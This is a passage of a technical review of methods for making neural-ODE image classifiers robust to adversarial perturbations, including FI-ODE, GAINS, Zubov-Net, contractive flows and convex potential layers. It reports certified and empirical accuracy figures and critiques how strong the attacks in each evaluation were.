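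On MNIST, FI-ODE had a clean accuracy of 99.35% and certified 95.75% of test images at an ℓ2 budget of 0.1 and 81.65% at 0.2. An earlier certificate for monotone equilibrium networks, which output the resting point of an iteration, reached 83.09% and 50.56% at the same budgets, and less than 7.37% on CIFAR-10.

Huang and colleagues' main application was a controller that keeps a simulated segway upright when its physical constants differ from their assumed values by up to 2%. LyaNet's basic training kept 90.2% of trajectories in the safe set with the assumed constants, but only 52.6% with the worst ones they could find. The full method kept all trajectories in the safe set and produced a certificate. A fine grid is computationally feasible for this system because it has only three state variables.

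### Certifying the solver as well

FI-ODE's proof applies to the exact differential equation. A solver that takes long steps could jump over the boundary, so the proof does not strictly cover the computed output. *Efficient Certified Training and Robustness Verification of Neural ODEs* (Zeqiri, Müller and colleagues, 2023) includes the solver in the certificate. Its system, GAINS, computes bounds on every state the solver could produce from any permitted input.

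Adaptive solvers make verification difficult because the step size depends on the image. A set of perturbed images leads to a continuous range of step sizes, and standard verification methods cannot follow infinitely many sequences of steps. GAINS therefore uses a modified solver that can only multiply or divide the step size by a fixed whole number, or leave it unchanged. This solver takes some additional steps, but the number of possible sequences is finite.

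That number still grows exponentially with the integration time, so GAINS merges sequences that reach the same time with the same next step size. For example, the solver might take one step of 1/2 for one perturbed image, but two steps of 1/4 for another and then double the step size. Both sequences reach time 1/2 with a next step of 1/2, so GAINS continues with one set of bounds that covers both states. Merging makes the computing time grow roughly with the square of the integration time and linearly with the state's dimension.

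The simplest bounds are intervals, which give a lowest and a highest value for each component. They can miss the effect of a stable flow. Under dz/dt = −z, an Euler step of size 0.5 maps z to z − 0.5z, so the interval [−1, 1] should shrink to [−0.5, 0.5]. Bounding the two terms separately gives [−1, 1] + [−0.5, 0.5] = [−1.5, 1.5], which is wider than the original interval. GAINS can instead use linear bounds, which express the output in terms of the input. These combine the two terms into 0.5z and recover the exact interval.

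FI-ODE and GAINS suit different networks. FI-ODE checks the velocity only on the decision boundary, so its bounds do not widen along the flow, but it requires a small number of classes and a network built around its energy function. GAINS needs no energy function, and Zeqiri and colleagues applied it to MNIST, FashionMNIST and medical time series. Its bounds must stay tight through every solver step, and training on an upper bound of the worst-case loss encourages this.

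### Projection onto a single stable equilibrium

FI-ODE verifies an energy condition after training. Another way is to build the condition into the equation so that no choice of weights can violate it. Luo, Zou and Huang (2025), in *Learning Aligned Stability in Neural ODEs Reconciling Accuracy with Robustness*, trace this approach to Kolter and Manek, who learned a convex Lyapunov function V together with the flow. Whenever the network proposes a velocity g that would not reduce V fast enough, a projection replaces it with the nearest velocity that does. If the required condition is ∇V · f ≤ −αV, that velocity is

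f = g − ∇V · max(0, ∇V · g + αV) / ‖∇V‖².

The correction removes only the excess movement in the direction of increasing V. A convex V has a single minimum, so every trajectory converges to the same equilibrium.

Zhao and colleagues pointed out that a single equilibrium draws all classes together, and Luo and colleagues object to the projection for this reason. The objection is strongest at long integration times. At T = 1 in their CIFAR-10 experiments, the projected network still had 90.03% clean accuracy, compared with 91.45% for a plain neural ODE.

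Later work applied the projection to deep equilibrium models, whose output is a state that an update rule leaves unchanged. This equilibrium has to depend on the image, or every image would get the same output. The concern with these Lyapunov-stable models is therefore that the equilibria of different classes may lie too close together.

### Zubov's equation

Luo and colleagues' Zubov-Net gives each class its own equilibrium and learns how far its region of attraction extends. It returns to the usual setup, where a ResNet-18 maps the image to the starting state of the flow. Luo and colleagues also designed it in response to SODEF, which gives every training image a separate equilibrium but does not account for the wider region belonging to a class.

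The method uses a theorem by the mathematician Vladimir Zubov. An ordinary Lyapunov function may prove convergence only for a small part of the region of attraction. Zubov's theorem describes the whole of it through a function W that is zero at the equilibrium, positive elsewhere and approaches 1 at the edge of the region. The states with W < 1 are exactly the region of attraction if and only if, inside it,

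dW/dt = −Φ · (1 − W),

where Φ is a continuous function that is zero at the equilibrium and positive elsewhere.

The flow dz/dt = −z + z³ gives a simple example. States between −1 and 1 converge to 0, and states beyond them move away. Taking W = z² gives

dW/dt = 2z · (−z + z³) = −2z² · (1 − z²),

which is Zubov's equation with Φ = 2z². The set W < 1 is the interval from −1 to 1, as it should be.

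### Energy functions as the classifier

Zubov-Net has one learned convex function V_i for each class i, with its minimum of zero at that class's equilibrium. It converts them into

W_i = 1 − e^(−V_i)

and outputs the class whose W_i is smallest at the final state. The functions that define the regions of attraction therefore also define the decision regions. Three losses train them together with the flow:

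- The consistency loss is the squared error in Zubov's equation. Training evaluates it along trajectories and at nearby states where a gradient search finds large errors.
- The classification loss lowers the W of the correct class at the final state relative to the others.
- The separation loss takes states on the edge of one class's region and raises the energy functions of all other classes there.

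An additional linear classifier supplies a conventional cross-entropy loss during training but has no part in the final prediction.

If the consistency loss were zero everywhere, the region W_y < 1 would be the true region of attraction of class y. A perturbed image would then keep its label as long as its starting state stayed in that region. From this Luo and colleagues derive the certified radius

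ε* = (1 − W_y(h(0))) / (L_φ · L_W),

where h(0) is the clean starting state and L_φ and L_W are the Lipschitz constants of the feature extractor and of W_y. The formula does address the feature extractor, which SODEF's theory left out.

However, the consistency loss cannot reach zero in a network of this form. In the one-dimensional example, W = z² corresponds to V = −ln(1 − z²), which becomes infinite at the edge of the region. Zubov-Net's V_i are finite at every state, so every W_i is below 1 everywhere, and each class's supposed region of attraction is the entire state space. These regions cannot all be correct, because a state cannot converge to ten different equilibria. Luo and colleagues prove that a zero consistency loss would make the regions of different classes disjoint, but here the regions all coincide.

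In training, the consistency loss levelled off at about 0.03, and the paper leaves a theory for approximate solutions to future work. It reports no value of ε* for any image. Computing one would require a useful bound on L_φ for a ResNet-18, and the result would not be a valid certificate while the consistency loss is above zero.

### Attacks on Zubov-Net

Luo and colleagues gave every network the same type of feature extractor and trained the networks on clean images. They solved the equation with Dopri5 up to T = 1, with a tolerance of 0.1 in training and 0.001 in validation. The iterative attacks took ten steps and had full access to the network. The table shows results for an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Jitter is an iterative attack with a different loss function.

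| Images and attack | ResNet-18 | SODEF | LyaNet | Zubov-Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, none | 91.11% | 90.19% | 88.34% | 91.29% |
| CIFAR-10, FGSM | 39.66% | 47.54% | 49.30% | 56.83% |
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 52.48% | 57.36% | 55.23% | 59.94% |
| CIFAR-10, APGD | 50.43% | 55.42% | 53.08% | 58.03% |
| CIFAR-10, Jitter | 18.30% | 29.95% | 30.28% | 44.87% |
| CIFAR-100, none | 70.44% | 70.38% | 70.24% | 71.54% |
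| CIFAR-100, PGD | 21.47% | 21.33% | 21.27% | 22.33% |
| CIFAR-100, Jitter | 7.36% | 7.78% | 12.85% | 16.44% |

Zubov-Net leads in every row, although by less than one point over the undefended ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 under PGD. Its average accuracy across all the paper's white-box attacks on CIFAR-10 was also higher than that of FxTS-Net (57.12% against 50.95%). FxTS-Net, an earlier network by the same three researchers and a colleague, requires the state to converge within a time set in advance.

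The absolute figures are not credible as measures of robustness. Ten steps of PGD did less damage than the single step of FGSM, which is a standard sign of a failing attack. The undefended ResNet-18 kept more than half its accuracy under PGD, so the problem lies at least partly in the attack and not in any one defence. Stronger attacks at 16/255 on CIFAR-10 give a very different picture:

| Attack, ε = 16/255 | Projected network | LyaNet | Zubov-Net |
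|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 56.77% | 55.16% | 59.37% |
| Transfer attack | 19.70% | 22.87% | 23.11% |
| Square Attack | 16.89% | 16.15% | 24.91% |
| AutoAttack | 3.31% | 4.32% | 6.84% |

The transfer attack used images computed on a ResNet-18 and a plain neural ODE, and Square Attack used no gradients. Both lowered accuracy far more than PGD did with full access to the network, so PGD's gradients were misleading or its search was poor. AutoAttack left Zubov-Net with 6.84% accuracy, nearly 53 points below the PGD figure at the same budget. That budget is twice the usual 8/255, at which accuracy might be higher, but the paper gives no AutoAttack results there. All these figures come from Zubov-Net's designers, including those for LyaNet, which a different group designed.

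Adaptive step sizes do not seem to be the cause. With fixed Euler steps of 0.1, accuracy under Jitter was 43.05%, close to the 44.87% with Dopri5. Most of the improvement over a plain neural ODE came from the new classifier rather than from matching the regions of attraction. The plain neural ODE kept 18.32% accuracy under Jitter. Using the energy functions as the classifier, without the consistency or separation loss, raised this to 42.94%, and adding both losses gained about two more points.

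Luo and colleagues also tested a stronger stability condition that let the energy fall faster than Zubov's equation prescribes. Without the separation loss, this doubled the energy's average rate of decrease, but it lowered clean accuracy from 90.74% to 89.81% and made the network slightly less accurate under every attack and type of noise tested. The attacks were weak, but the result does not support the idea that faster energy loss increases robustness.

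Adversarial training had a much larger effect. Combining Zubov-Net with TRADES raised its accuracy under AutoAttack at 16/255 from 6.84% to 25.81%. The best of three adversarially trained networks without Zubov-Net's design reached 25.13%, so the design added 0.68 points, and 0.91 points of clean accuracy. SODEF's larger reported gain on top of TRADES disappeared when Croce and colleagues computed the attack without the ODE block. Zubov-Net could be tested similarly by computing perturbations on its auxiliary linear classifier, or on the feature extractor alone, and applying them to the full network.

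## Contractive neural ODEs: making all trajectories converge

FI-ODE and Zubov-Net control where a trajectory goes by giving each class its own energy function. A contractive flow does not use the classes. It makes the trajectory of an attacked image approach that of the clean image, wherever the clean one is heading. Unlike convergence to an equilibrium, this limits the effect of a perturbation when the network stops. But it also brings images of different classes closer together, so three recent methods control how fast distances change instead of contracting as strongly as possible.

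### From the logarithmic norm to a bound on distances

In a linear system, a perturbation grows by a factor of at most e^(μt), where μ is the logarithmic norm of the matrix. The same limit applies to a nonlinear flow if μ bounds the logarithmic norm of its Jacobian at every state. Let z and z̃ be the trajectories of a clean and an attacked image, and let δ = z̃ − z. Their velocities differ by

f(z̃) − f(z) = J̄δ,

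where J̄ is the average of the Jacobian of f along the straight line from z to z̃. This average also has a logarithmic norm of at most μ, so the argument for linear systems applies to δ and gives

‖δ(T)‖ ≤ e^(μT) · ‖δ(0)‖.

With μ = −0.5 and T = 2, the factor is e^(−1) ≈ 0.37. An attacker who moves the starting state by 0.1 can then move the final state by at most 0.037.

Grönwall's inequality, which Yan and colleagues cited for TisODE, has the same form but uses the Lipschitz constant K of f in place of μ. K is never negative, so the inequality cannot show that a flow contracts. For example, dz/dt = −0.5z has K = 0.5, so the bound on the distance between two trajectories at T = 2 is 2.7 times their initial distance, although the distance shrinks to 0.37 times its initial value.

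Whether a flow contracts also depends on how one measures distance. De Marinis, Murari and colleagues (2025), in *Approximation properties of neural ODEs*, use the general definition

μ(A) = lim (‖I + hA‖ − 1)/h, as h falls to 0,

which is the fastest relative growth over a vanishingly small Euler step. In the ℓ2 norm this agrees with the earlier definition. In the ℓ∞ norm it gives the largest value, over the rows, of the diagonal entry plus the absolute values of the other entries. For the matrix [[−1, 1.5], [0, −1]], the two results are −0.25 and 0.5. The Euclidean length of a perturbation therefore always shrinks in this system, but its largest component can grow for a while. All three methods below control Euclidean distances, while many of the attacks limit the largest change to any pixel.

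### What contraction costs

Suppose the starting states of a cat image and a dog image are 10 apart. Their final states are at most 3.7 apart with μT = −1, and at most 0.067 apart with μT = −5. If the linear classifier stretches distances by a factor of at most 1, the difference between the "cat" and "dog" scores can change by at most √2 times the final distance from one image to the other. This change must be at least the sum of the two images' margins, so the margins add up to at most 5.2 with μT = −1 and 0.095 with μT = −5.

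A classifier with larger weights could restore the margins, but it would enlarge the attacker's perturbation by the same factor. De Marinis, Murari and colleagues study networks with one hidden layer that use the flow of a neural ODE as the activation function. They show that these networks can still approximate every continuous function as closely as desired when either the flow's Lipschitz constant or the outer weights are limited, because the unrestricted part compensates. Limiting both removes this ability. A bound on the flow alone therefore doesn't prevent the whole network from being very sensitive to its input.

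In his thesis, *Stability and approximation properties of neural ordinary differential equations*, De Marinis (2025) derives upper and lower bounds on the approximation error to explain why stability reduces accuracy. A defence based on contraction therefore loses some accuracy, and the practical problem is choosing how much contraction to require.

### Penalties on the Jacobian and the weights

Zakwan, Xu and Ferrari Trecate first designed a Hamiltonian network that contracts by construction. In *Robust Convolution Neural ODEs via Contractivity-promoting regularization* (2025), they instead add a penalty to the training loss to encourage contraction. Their condition for contraction is that J + Jᵀ + ρI has only negative eigenvalues at every state, where J is the Jacobian and ρ > 0 sets the rate. The penalty is the amount by which the largest eigenvalue exceeds zero, summed over the states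 that the training images visit. They give the contraction rate as ρ, but the condition guarantees only ρ/2, because it puts the logarithmic norm of J below −ρ/2.

Computing the Jacobian at every step is expensive, so they derive a second penalty that needs only the weights. It applies to flows of the form

dx/dt = σ(Wx + b),

where the slope of the activation function σ always lies between two positive numbers, κ₁ and κ₂. The flow contracts if every diagonal weight W_ii is negative and

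2κ₁|W_ii| > ρ + κ₂ · Σ_{j≠i}(|W_ij| + |W_ji|).

SODEF similarly compares diagonal and off-diagonal entries, but it does so for the Jacobian at particular states, whereas the limits on the slopes here cover every state. In a convolutional network, the diagonal entries of W are the centre weights of the filters that connect each channel to itself. Sums of filter weights bound the off-diagonal entries, so the comparison doesn't require constructing the full matrix W.

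The condition is strict. In the experiments, the slopes range from 0.1 to 1 and ρ is 2, so each diagonal weight must exceed 10 plus five times the sum of the off-diagonal weights in its row and column. A flow that satisfied this would mostly make each feature decay separately, with little mixing between neighbouring pixels or channels. Zakwan and colleagues note that adjusting the diagonal weights would enforce the condition exactly, but their experiments only encourage it through the penalty, and they do not report how closely the trained networks satisfied it.

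They trained ten plain and ten penalised networks on each of two datasets. The table gives the average accuracies. The strength of the salt-and-pepper noise is the proportion of pixels altered.

| Noise or attack | MNIST, plain | MNIST, penalised | Fashion-MNIST, plain | Fashion-MNIST, penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 98% | 88% | 88% |
| Gaussian, standard deviation 0.1 | 65% | 94% | 75% | 85% |
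| Gaussian, standard deviation 0.3 | 37% | 62% | 35% | 55% |
| Salt and pepper, 10% of pixels | 76% | 88% | 69% | 75% |
| Salt and pepper, 30% of pixels | 42% | 48% | 38% | 42% |
| FGSM, ε = 0.01 | 92% | 95% | 63% | 72% |
| FGSM, ε = 0.03 | 42% | 68% | 13% | 28% |
| PGD, ε = 0.01 | 91% | 95% | 62% | 71% |
| PGD, ε = 0.03 | 36% | 66% | 11% | 26% |

The penalty did not reduce clean accuracy on either dataset. The largest gain was 34 percentage points, on MNIST with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.2. Results also varied less between training runs; with Gaussian noise of 0.1 on MNIST, the standard deviation across the ten networks fell from 23 points to 4. Gradient masking cannot explain the gains against random noise, which is generated without gradients.

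But the guaranteed contraction is too weak to explain these results. The flow runs only until T = 0.1, so even a network that fully satisfied the condition would be guaranteed to shrink distances by only about 10%. The trained flow may contract much more, since a feature with slope 1 and a diagonal weight of −10 shrinks to 37% of its size in that time. The plain network's flow may also expand distances, in which case removing the expansion would help. Zakwan and colleagues did not measure how much either flow contracts or expands distances.

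Raising ρ from 0.1 to 15 on MNIST increased the guaranteed shrinkage from 0.5% to 53% but barely changed average accuracy on clean, noisy or FGSM-attacked images. Changing the weight of the penalty from 0.1 to 50 also had little effect. The robustness therefore seems to come from something other than the chosen contraction rate, perhaps the smaller off-diagonal weights that the penalty favours at any value of ρ.

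The attacks were weak. The largest perturbation tested on MNIST was ε = 0.03, a tenth of the 0.3 used in the tests of TisODE and SODEF, and the evaluation included neither AutoAttack nor a gradient-free attack. To check for gradient masking, Zakwan and colleagues computed adversarial MNIST images on a plain network and applied them to the penalised networks. With PGD at ε = 0.03, the penalised networks' accuracy was 89.3% on these transferred images and 64.9% under direct attack. The researchers concluded that the gradients were not masked.

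The result rules out only severe masking, because a direct attack can outperform a transfer attack and still miss many adversarial images, especially when the two networks were trained separately and have different features. The transfer attack that removed SODEF's gain used a network with the same feature extractor.

### The smallest change to the weights

With a penalty, training determines the final contraction rate. In *Improving the robustness of neural ODEs with minimal weight perturbation*, De Marinis and colleagues instead choose a bound on the logarithmic norm and change the weights until the flow meets it. The bound can be positive, so distances between trajectories may grow by a moderate factor. They consider this a better compromise than strict contraction, which can lower accuracy.

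Their basic flow also has the form dx/dt = σ(Ax + b), with slopes between a positive number m and 1. Its Jacobian at any state is DA, where D is a diagonal matrix that holds the slope for each component. The relevant quantity is therefore the largest logarithmic norm of DA over all permitted D, and it can be much larger than that of A. For example,

A = [[−1, 1.5], [−1.5, −1]]

has a logarithmic norm of −1. If the first component has slope 1 and the second has slope 0.1, DA is [[−1, 1.5], [−0.15, −0.1]], whose logarithmic norm is about 0.26. The flow can then expand distances even though A alone describes a contraction.

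An earlier paper, *Contractivity of neural ODEs* (2024), starts from a fixed matrix and finds the largest range of slopes for which DA stays below a given bound. For the matrix above, the flow contracts if all slopes lie between about 0.29 and 1. The new method fixes the range of slopes and changes the matrix. Given a target c, it looks for the smallest Δ such that

max over D of μ(D(A + Δ)) = c,

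where the size of Δ is its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

If A already meets the target, no change is necessary. Otherwise the algorithm writes Δ as sE, where s is the size of the change and E is a matrix of size 1 that gives its direction, and it searches for the two separately:

- The inner level keeps s fixed and looks for the best direction E. It computes the eigenvalues of the symmetric part of D(A + sE) for the worst D it can find, and adds up the squares of the amounts by which they exceed c. It then follows the gradient of this sum downhill, rescaling E to size 1 after each step.
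- The outer level increases s by a version of Newton's method until no eigenvalue exceeds c, running the inner level again for each new s.

A minimal change can be much smaller than a simple one. Suppose all slopes equal 1 and the symmetric part of a 64 × 64 matrix has one eigenvalue of 3.5, with the rest below 1. Subtracting 2.5 along the large eigenvalue's eigenvector is enough to reach c = 1, and that change has size 2.5. Subtracting 2.5 from every diagonal entry also works, but that change has size 2.5 × √64 = 20 and speeds up decay in 63 directions that already met the target.

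The algorithm may not find the worst D. The logarithmic norm is a convex function of D, so its maximum occurs where every slope is either m or 1. With 64 components there are 2⁶⁴ such combinations. The algorithm switches slopes between the two values according to the sign of the gradient and stops when nothing changes. In a three-dimensional example in the paper, two different combinations satisfied this stopping condition. The method therefore enforces the bound for the worst D it finds, but doesn't prove that no worse one exists. The search for Δ can also stop at a local minimum, so the change may not be the smallest possible.

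### Accuracy at different attack sizes

De Marinis and colleagues used small networks with a 64-dimensional state and T = 1. One linear layer produced the starting state for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and three convolutional layers produced it for CIFAR-10 and SVHN. They first trained an ordinary network and applied the algorithm to its matrix A. Then they froze the new matrix and retrained the other parameters, so training could not undo the bound. Retraining doubles the training time. The algorithm takes a few seconds for a 64 × 64 matrix and several minutes for a 1,000 × 1,000 one.

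During retraining, they keep the norms of the layers before the flow at the values from the ordinary network and set the norm of the final layer to 1. For MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the Lipschitz constant of the whole network is then at most

e^c · ‖A₁‖,

where A₁ is the matrix of the first layer. Unlike the stability proofs for TisODE and SODEF, this bound covers the path from the image to the output. It could also provide certified radii through the Lipschitz-margin formula, but the paper reports none. The norms of the earlier layers are all above 1, and on CIFAR-10 and SVHN the bound contains the product of three of them, so the certificates could be very small.

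The table gives accuracy under FGSM. The diagonal method restricts Δ to changes in the diagonal entries of A. The non-expansive network uses an equation that keeps distances from growing.

| Images and attack size | Plain neural ODE | Minimal change | Diagonal change | Non-expansive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, none | 97.67% | 97.72% | 97.79% | 90.20% |
| MNIST, ε = 0.06 | 49.54% | 83.71% | 79.57% | 74.51% |
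| MNIST, ε = 0.12 | 6.20% | 46.89% | 46.71% | 43.72% |
| Fashion-MNIST, none | 88.24% | 88.44% | 88.35% | 83.32% |
| Fashion-MNIST, ε = 0.03 | 41.97% | 65.11% | 68.32% | 62.86% |
| Fashion-MNIST, ε = 0.06 | 10.94% | 43.96% | 53.01% | 41.43% |
| CIFAR-10, none | 74.62% | 76.23% | 75.86% | 75.15% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 0.003 | 50.73% | 60.31% | 60.39% | 57.55% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 0.006 | 32.11% | 47.27% | 47.87% | 41.03% |
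| SVHN, none | 91.73% | 92.18% | 91.89% | 90.71% |
| SVHN, ε = 0.006 | 57.19% | 73.12% | 72.46% | 71.06% |
| SVHN, ε = 0.012 | 28.20% | 53.25% | 53.38% | 47.86% |

The changed networks did better than the plain one at every attack size. The non-expansive network lost about seven points of clean accuracy on MNIST and five on Fashion-MNIST, which supports the case for a moderate bound, but it lost none on CIFAR-10. Gains were similar under one-step attacks in the ℓ2 norm. On SVHN with an ℓ2 budget of 0.42, for example, the minimal change raised accuracy from 26.41% to 48.85%.

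A smaller change to A did not always make the network more robust. On Fashion-MNIST at ε = 0.06, the diagonal method was nine percentage points more accurate than the unrestricted one. Adding a multiple of the identity matrix, the simplest way to meet a bound, gave 45.97% accuracy, two points more than the unrestricted method.

De Marinis and colleagues chose c by cross-validation separately for each attack size, so different rows of the table may describe different networks. A real defender has to choose one network without knowing the size of the attack. The plain network also had no limit on the norm of its final layer, so some of the contractive network's gain may come from having that limit and not from the flow. Testing an ordinary network with the same limits on its outer layers but an unchanged A would separate the two effects.

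They also tested SODEF's fixed class vectors without its stable flow. At ε = 0.006 on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 30.39%, slightly below the plain network's 32.11%. Kang and colleagues had found a large benefit from such vectors in a small experiment, so the effect seems to depend on the rest of the network.

The attacks were even weaker than those of Zakwan and colleagues, because each took a single step. The largest CIFAR-10 budget, 0.006, is about 1.5/255, less than a fifth of the usual 8/255. These results don't show how the networks would perform under PGD or AutoAttack. The first version of the paper, *Stability of neural ODEs by a control over the expansivity* (2025), covered only MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. The revision added two harder datasets and comparisons with other methods, but no iterative attack.

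### Suppressing growth early in the flow

The logarithmic norm limits growth at every state the flow could reach, including states that no image comes near. Finite-time Lyapunov exponents measure the growth that actually occurs near one trajectory. Let Y(t) be the matrix of derivatives of the state at time t with respect to the starting state. It follows

dY/dt = J(z(t)) · Y, with Y(0) = I.

The singular values of Y(T) are the factors by which the flow has stretched small displacements in different directions. Each gives an exponent, and the largest exponent is the λ of the first section. If the logarithmic norm is at most μ everywhere, λ is at most μ.

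How large the exponent has to be near a decision boundary depends on how far the flow separates the classes. Suppose that two inputs of different classes are a distance d apart and end a distance D apart. The flow stretches the line between them into a curve at least D long, so at some point on the line the growth factor is at least D/d, and

λ ≥ (1/T) · ln(D/d).

If the inputs start 0.2 apart and end 4 apart at T = 10, the exponent reaches at least 0.3 somewhere on the line between them. The decision boundary also crosses this line, so large exponents tend to appear near it. A network could avoid large exponents by leaving the separation to its final layer, but that layer would then need large weights, which would make it sensitive to perturbations.

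Kuehn and Wöhrer trained two networks on 4,000 points of their half-moon data, one with the same weights throughout and one that switched between five sets of weights. In both, the early part of the flow straightened the curved boundary between the classes, and the later part moved the classes further apart. The flow stretched displacements most strongly near the start.

They therefore penalised growth only up to an early time T₁, by adding

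γ · average of max{λ over [0, T₁], 0.05}

to the training loss. The threshold of 0.05 means that the penalty ignores slow growth. With T = 10, they set T₁ to 2 for the first network and 6 for the second. The band of inputs for which the network gave both classes a probability between 40% and 60% became wider, and the large exponents in the centre of the plane mostly disappeared. The networks still separated the two half-moons. A penalty on the whole flow had no such effect.

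Kuehn and Wöhrer interpret the wider band as greater robustness, because inputs near the boundary no longer receive confident wrong labels and an attack may be easier to detect. But a label changes when an input crosses the boundary, however uncertain the network is there, and dividing all scores by a constant greater than 1 would widen the band without moving the boundary. Kuehn and Wöhrer did not measure the distance from the data to the boundary or attack the networks, so they did not show that the penalty makes labels harder to change. The penalty also gives no guarantee for perturbations of a given size, because it only encourages small exponents at the training points, and an exponent describes infinitesimal perturbations.

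Kuehn and Wöhrer leave tests on images to future work. They expect to need several of the largest exponents, instead of one, in high dimensions. The computation needed for the penalty's gradient grows with the square of T₁, which is another reason to penalise only the early flow. Large networks may also be a problem. Kuehn and Wöhrer cite work by Storm and colleagues on ordinary feedforward networks, in which the link between large exponents and the decision boundary held for narrow networks. In sufficiently wide networks, the exponents were positive everywhere because the final layer could separate the classes on its own.

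## Convex potential flows: energy descent with a certified radius

The contractive methods above use a penalty or a numerical search to limit how far the flow stretches distances, but their experiments do not prove that the trained networks stay within the limit. A flow that descends a convex energy cannot increase the distance between two states, whatever its weights, so it needs no such enforcement. Meunier, Delattre and colleagues (2021) built image classifiers from such flows in *A Dynamical System Perspective for Lipschitz Neural Networks*. Their guarantee covers the whole classifier, from pixels to scores, and holds for the finite layers the computer runs as well as for the differential equation.

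### Why convexity prevents stretching

Let φ be a convex function of the state, and let the state follow dx/dt = −∇φ(x). The energy φ then falls at the rate ‖∇φ(x)‖². If x and z are the trajectories of a clean and an attacked image,

d/dt ‖x − z‖² = 2(x − z)ᵀ(dx/dt − dz/dt)

= −2(x − z)ᵀ(∇φ(x) − ∇φ(z))

≤ 0.

The last line uses convexity. In one dimension, convexity means the slope of φ never decreases from left to right, so the state further to the right moves left at least as fast as the other.

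The proof fails without convexity. The flow dx/dt = x − x³ decreases φ = x⁴/4 − x²/2, which has two wells and is not convex. States that start at 0.01 and −0.01 end up near 1 and −1.

The proof still holds after adding a linear term Ax with a skew-symmetric matrix A, because the term contributes 2(x − z)ᵀA(x − z) = 0 to the rate of change of the squared distance. The combined flow may increase φ at times, but distances still do not grow. SONet put its skew-symmetric matrix inside an activation function, where this cancellation fails. Meunier and colleagues prove that a function whose Jacobian is skew-symmetric everywhere must be linear, so the nonlinear part of such a flow has to come from φ.

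Distances need not shrink either. Where φ is flat in some direction, two states separated in that direction stay the same distance apart, so the flow doesn't have to bring the classes closer together.

### From the flow to a layer

An Euler step of size h replaces x with x − h∇φ(x). Writing g for ∇φ(x) − ∇φ(z), the step changes the squared distance between x and z by

−2h(x − z)ᵀg + h²‖g‖².

The first term comes from the flow and is never positive, while the second comes from overshooting and grows with the square of h. If the gradient of φ has Lipschitz constant L, convexity also gives (x − z)ᵀg ≥ ‖g‖²/L. The total change is then at most −h(2/L − h)‖g‖², so distances cannot grow if h ≤ 2/L.

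Meunier and colleagues use an energy with the gradient Wᵀσ(Wx + b), where W and b hold learned weights and σ is a non-decreasing activation function with slopes of at most 1, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. For this energy L is at most ‖W‖², where ‖W‖ is the largest singular value of W. Taking the longest safe step gives the convex potential layer (CPL):

x − (2/‖W‖²) · Wᵀσ(Wx + b).

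Suppose the state x is a single number, with W = 2, b = 0 and σ = ReLU. The flow is dx/dt = −4x for positive x, and negative states don't change. The limit on the step size is 2/4 = 0.5. The table shows two states that start 0.1 apart.

| Step size h | 1.0 becomes | 1.1 becomes | New distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | −0.6 | −0.66 | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | −1.0 | −1.1 | 0.1 |
| 1 | −3.0 | −3.3 | 0.3 |

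At h = 1 the step triples the distance, although the exact flow only shrinks it. The row with h = 0.5 is the convex potential layer, which maps positive x to −x and leaves negative x unchanged, so it computes −|x|. The exact flow never carries a positive state past zero, so the layer approximates the flow poorly. This doesn't weaken the certificate, because the proof applies directly to the layer.

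The skew-symmetric term needs a different method because an Euler step can increase distances. The step turns x into x + Ax, whose squared length is ‖x‖² + ‖Ax‖², which is larger than ‖x‖² unless Ax is zero. The midpoint method and the exact solution both give orthogonal matrices, which preserve all distances. Meunier and colleagues point out that two earlier designs, Cayley layers and skew orthogonal convolutions (SOC), correspond to these two methods, respectively. Their own networks use only the convex part.

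The layer's safety depends on the estimate of ‖W‖. Meunier and colleagues compute it by power iteration, with one iteration per training step and 100 per layer before they compute certificates. Brau and colleagues warn that this method approaches the norm from below, so stopping early gives too small a value. In the example, using 1.9 instead of 2 would lengthen the step to 0.554, and distances between positive states would grow by 22%. Gram iteration avoids this problem by approaching the norm from above.

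Programming errors can also invalidate a certificate. Brau and colleagues describe a formal check of the software for GloRo, another type of Lipschitz-bounded network. The check exposed flaws that let a model be certified on 98.42% of MNIST test images at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58, even though attacks found adversarial inputs within that radius.

### Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10

The networks stack convex potential layers, each with its own W and so its own energy. Zero padding adds channels, and pooling and truncation reduce dimensions, but none of these operations increases distances. The whole network's Lipschitz constant is therefore at most 1, and the margin formula certifies a radius of m/√2 for an input with margin m. A CIFAR-10 image needs a margin of 0.2 for a certified ℓ2 radius of 36/255, and 0.6 for 108/255.

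Margins this small would be little evidence of robustness in an ordinary network. In an example from Brau and colleagues, a conventional residual network has a margin of 10.2 on a CIFAR-10 image, but a perturbation of about 0.07 is enough to remove it. A Lipschitz-bounded classifier has a certified radius of about 0.24 at the same image.

Meunier and colleagues report these results, averaged over three training runs:

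| Network | Clean | Certified, 36/255 | Certified, 72/255 | Certified, 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPL, small | 75.6% | 62.3% | 46.9% | 32.2% |
| CPL, extra large | 78.5% | 64.4% | 48.0% | 33.0% |
| Cayley | 74.6% | 61.4% | 46.4% | 32.1% |
| SOC, 20 layers | 78.0% | 62.7% | 46.0% | 30.3% |

The largest CPL network leads at every radius, but by less than two points at 36/255. It takes more than seven times as long to train as the small CPL network and gains about two points over it at that radius. An improved SOC network did better at the largest radius, with 36.0%. On CIFAR-100, the largest CPL network certified 33.4% of images at 36/255, slightly below SOC's 34.4%.

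The gap was much wider under a ten-step ℓ2 PGD attack. At a budget of 0.8, the small CPL network beat a ten-layer SOC network by more than ten points of accuracy. Meunier and colleagues suggest that CPL's true Lipschitz constant may be well below 1, so its certificates understate its robustness. But ten-step PGD is a weak test, and the shrinking may have weakened the gradients, as it probably did in SODEF.

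### Later networks with Lipschitz constant 1

A convex potential layer uses one step size for all its hidden units, set by the largest singular value of W. SLL, a layer by Araujo and colleagues (2023), gives each unit its own step size, computed from sums of products of the weights without power iteration. AOL, by Prach and Lampert (2022), rescales an ordinary linear layer in a similar way. BRONet, by Lai and colleagues (2025), uses reflections, which preserve distances exactly.

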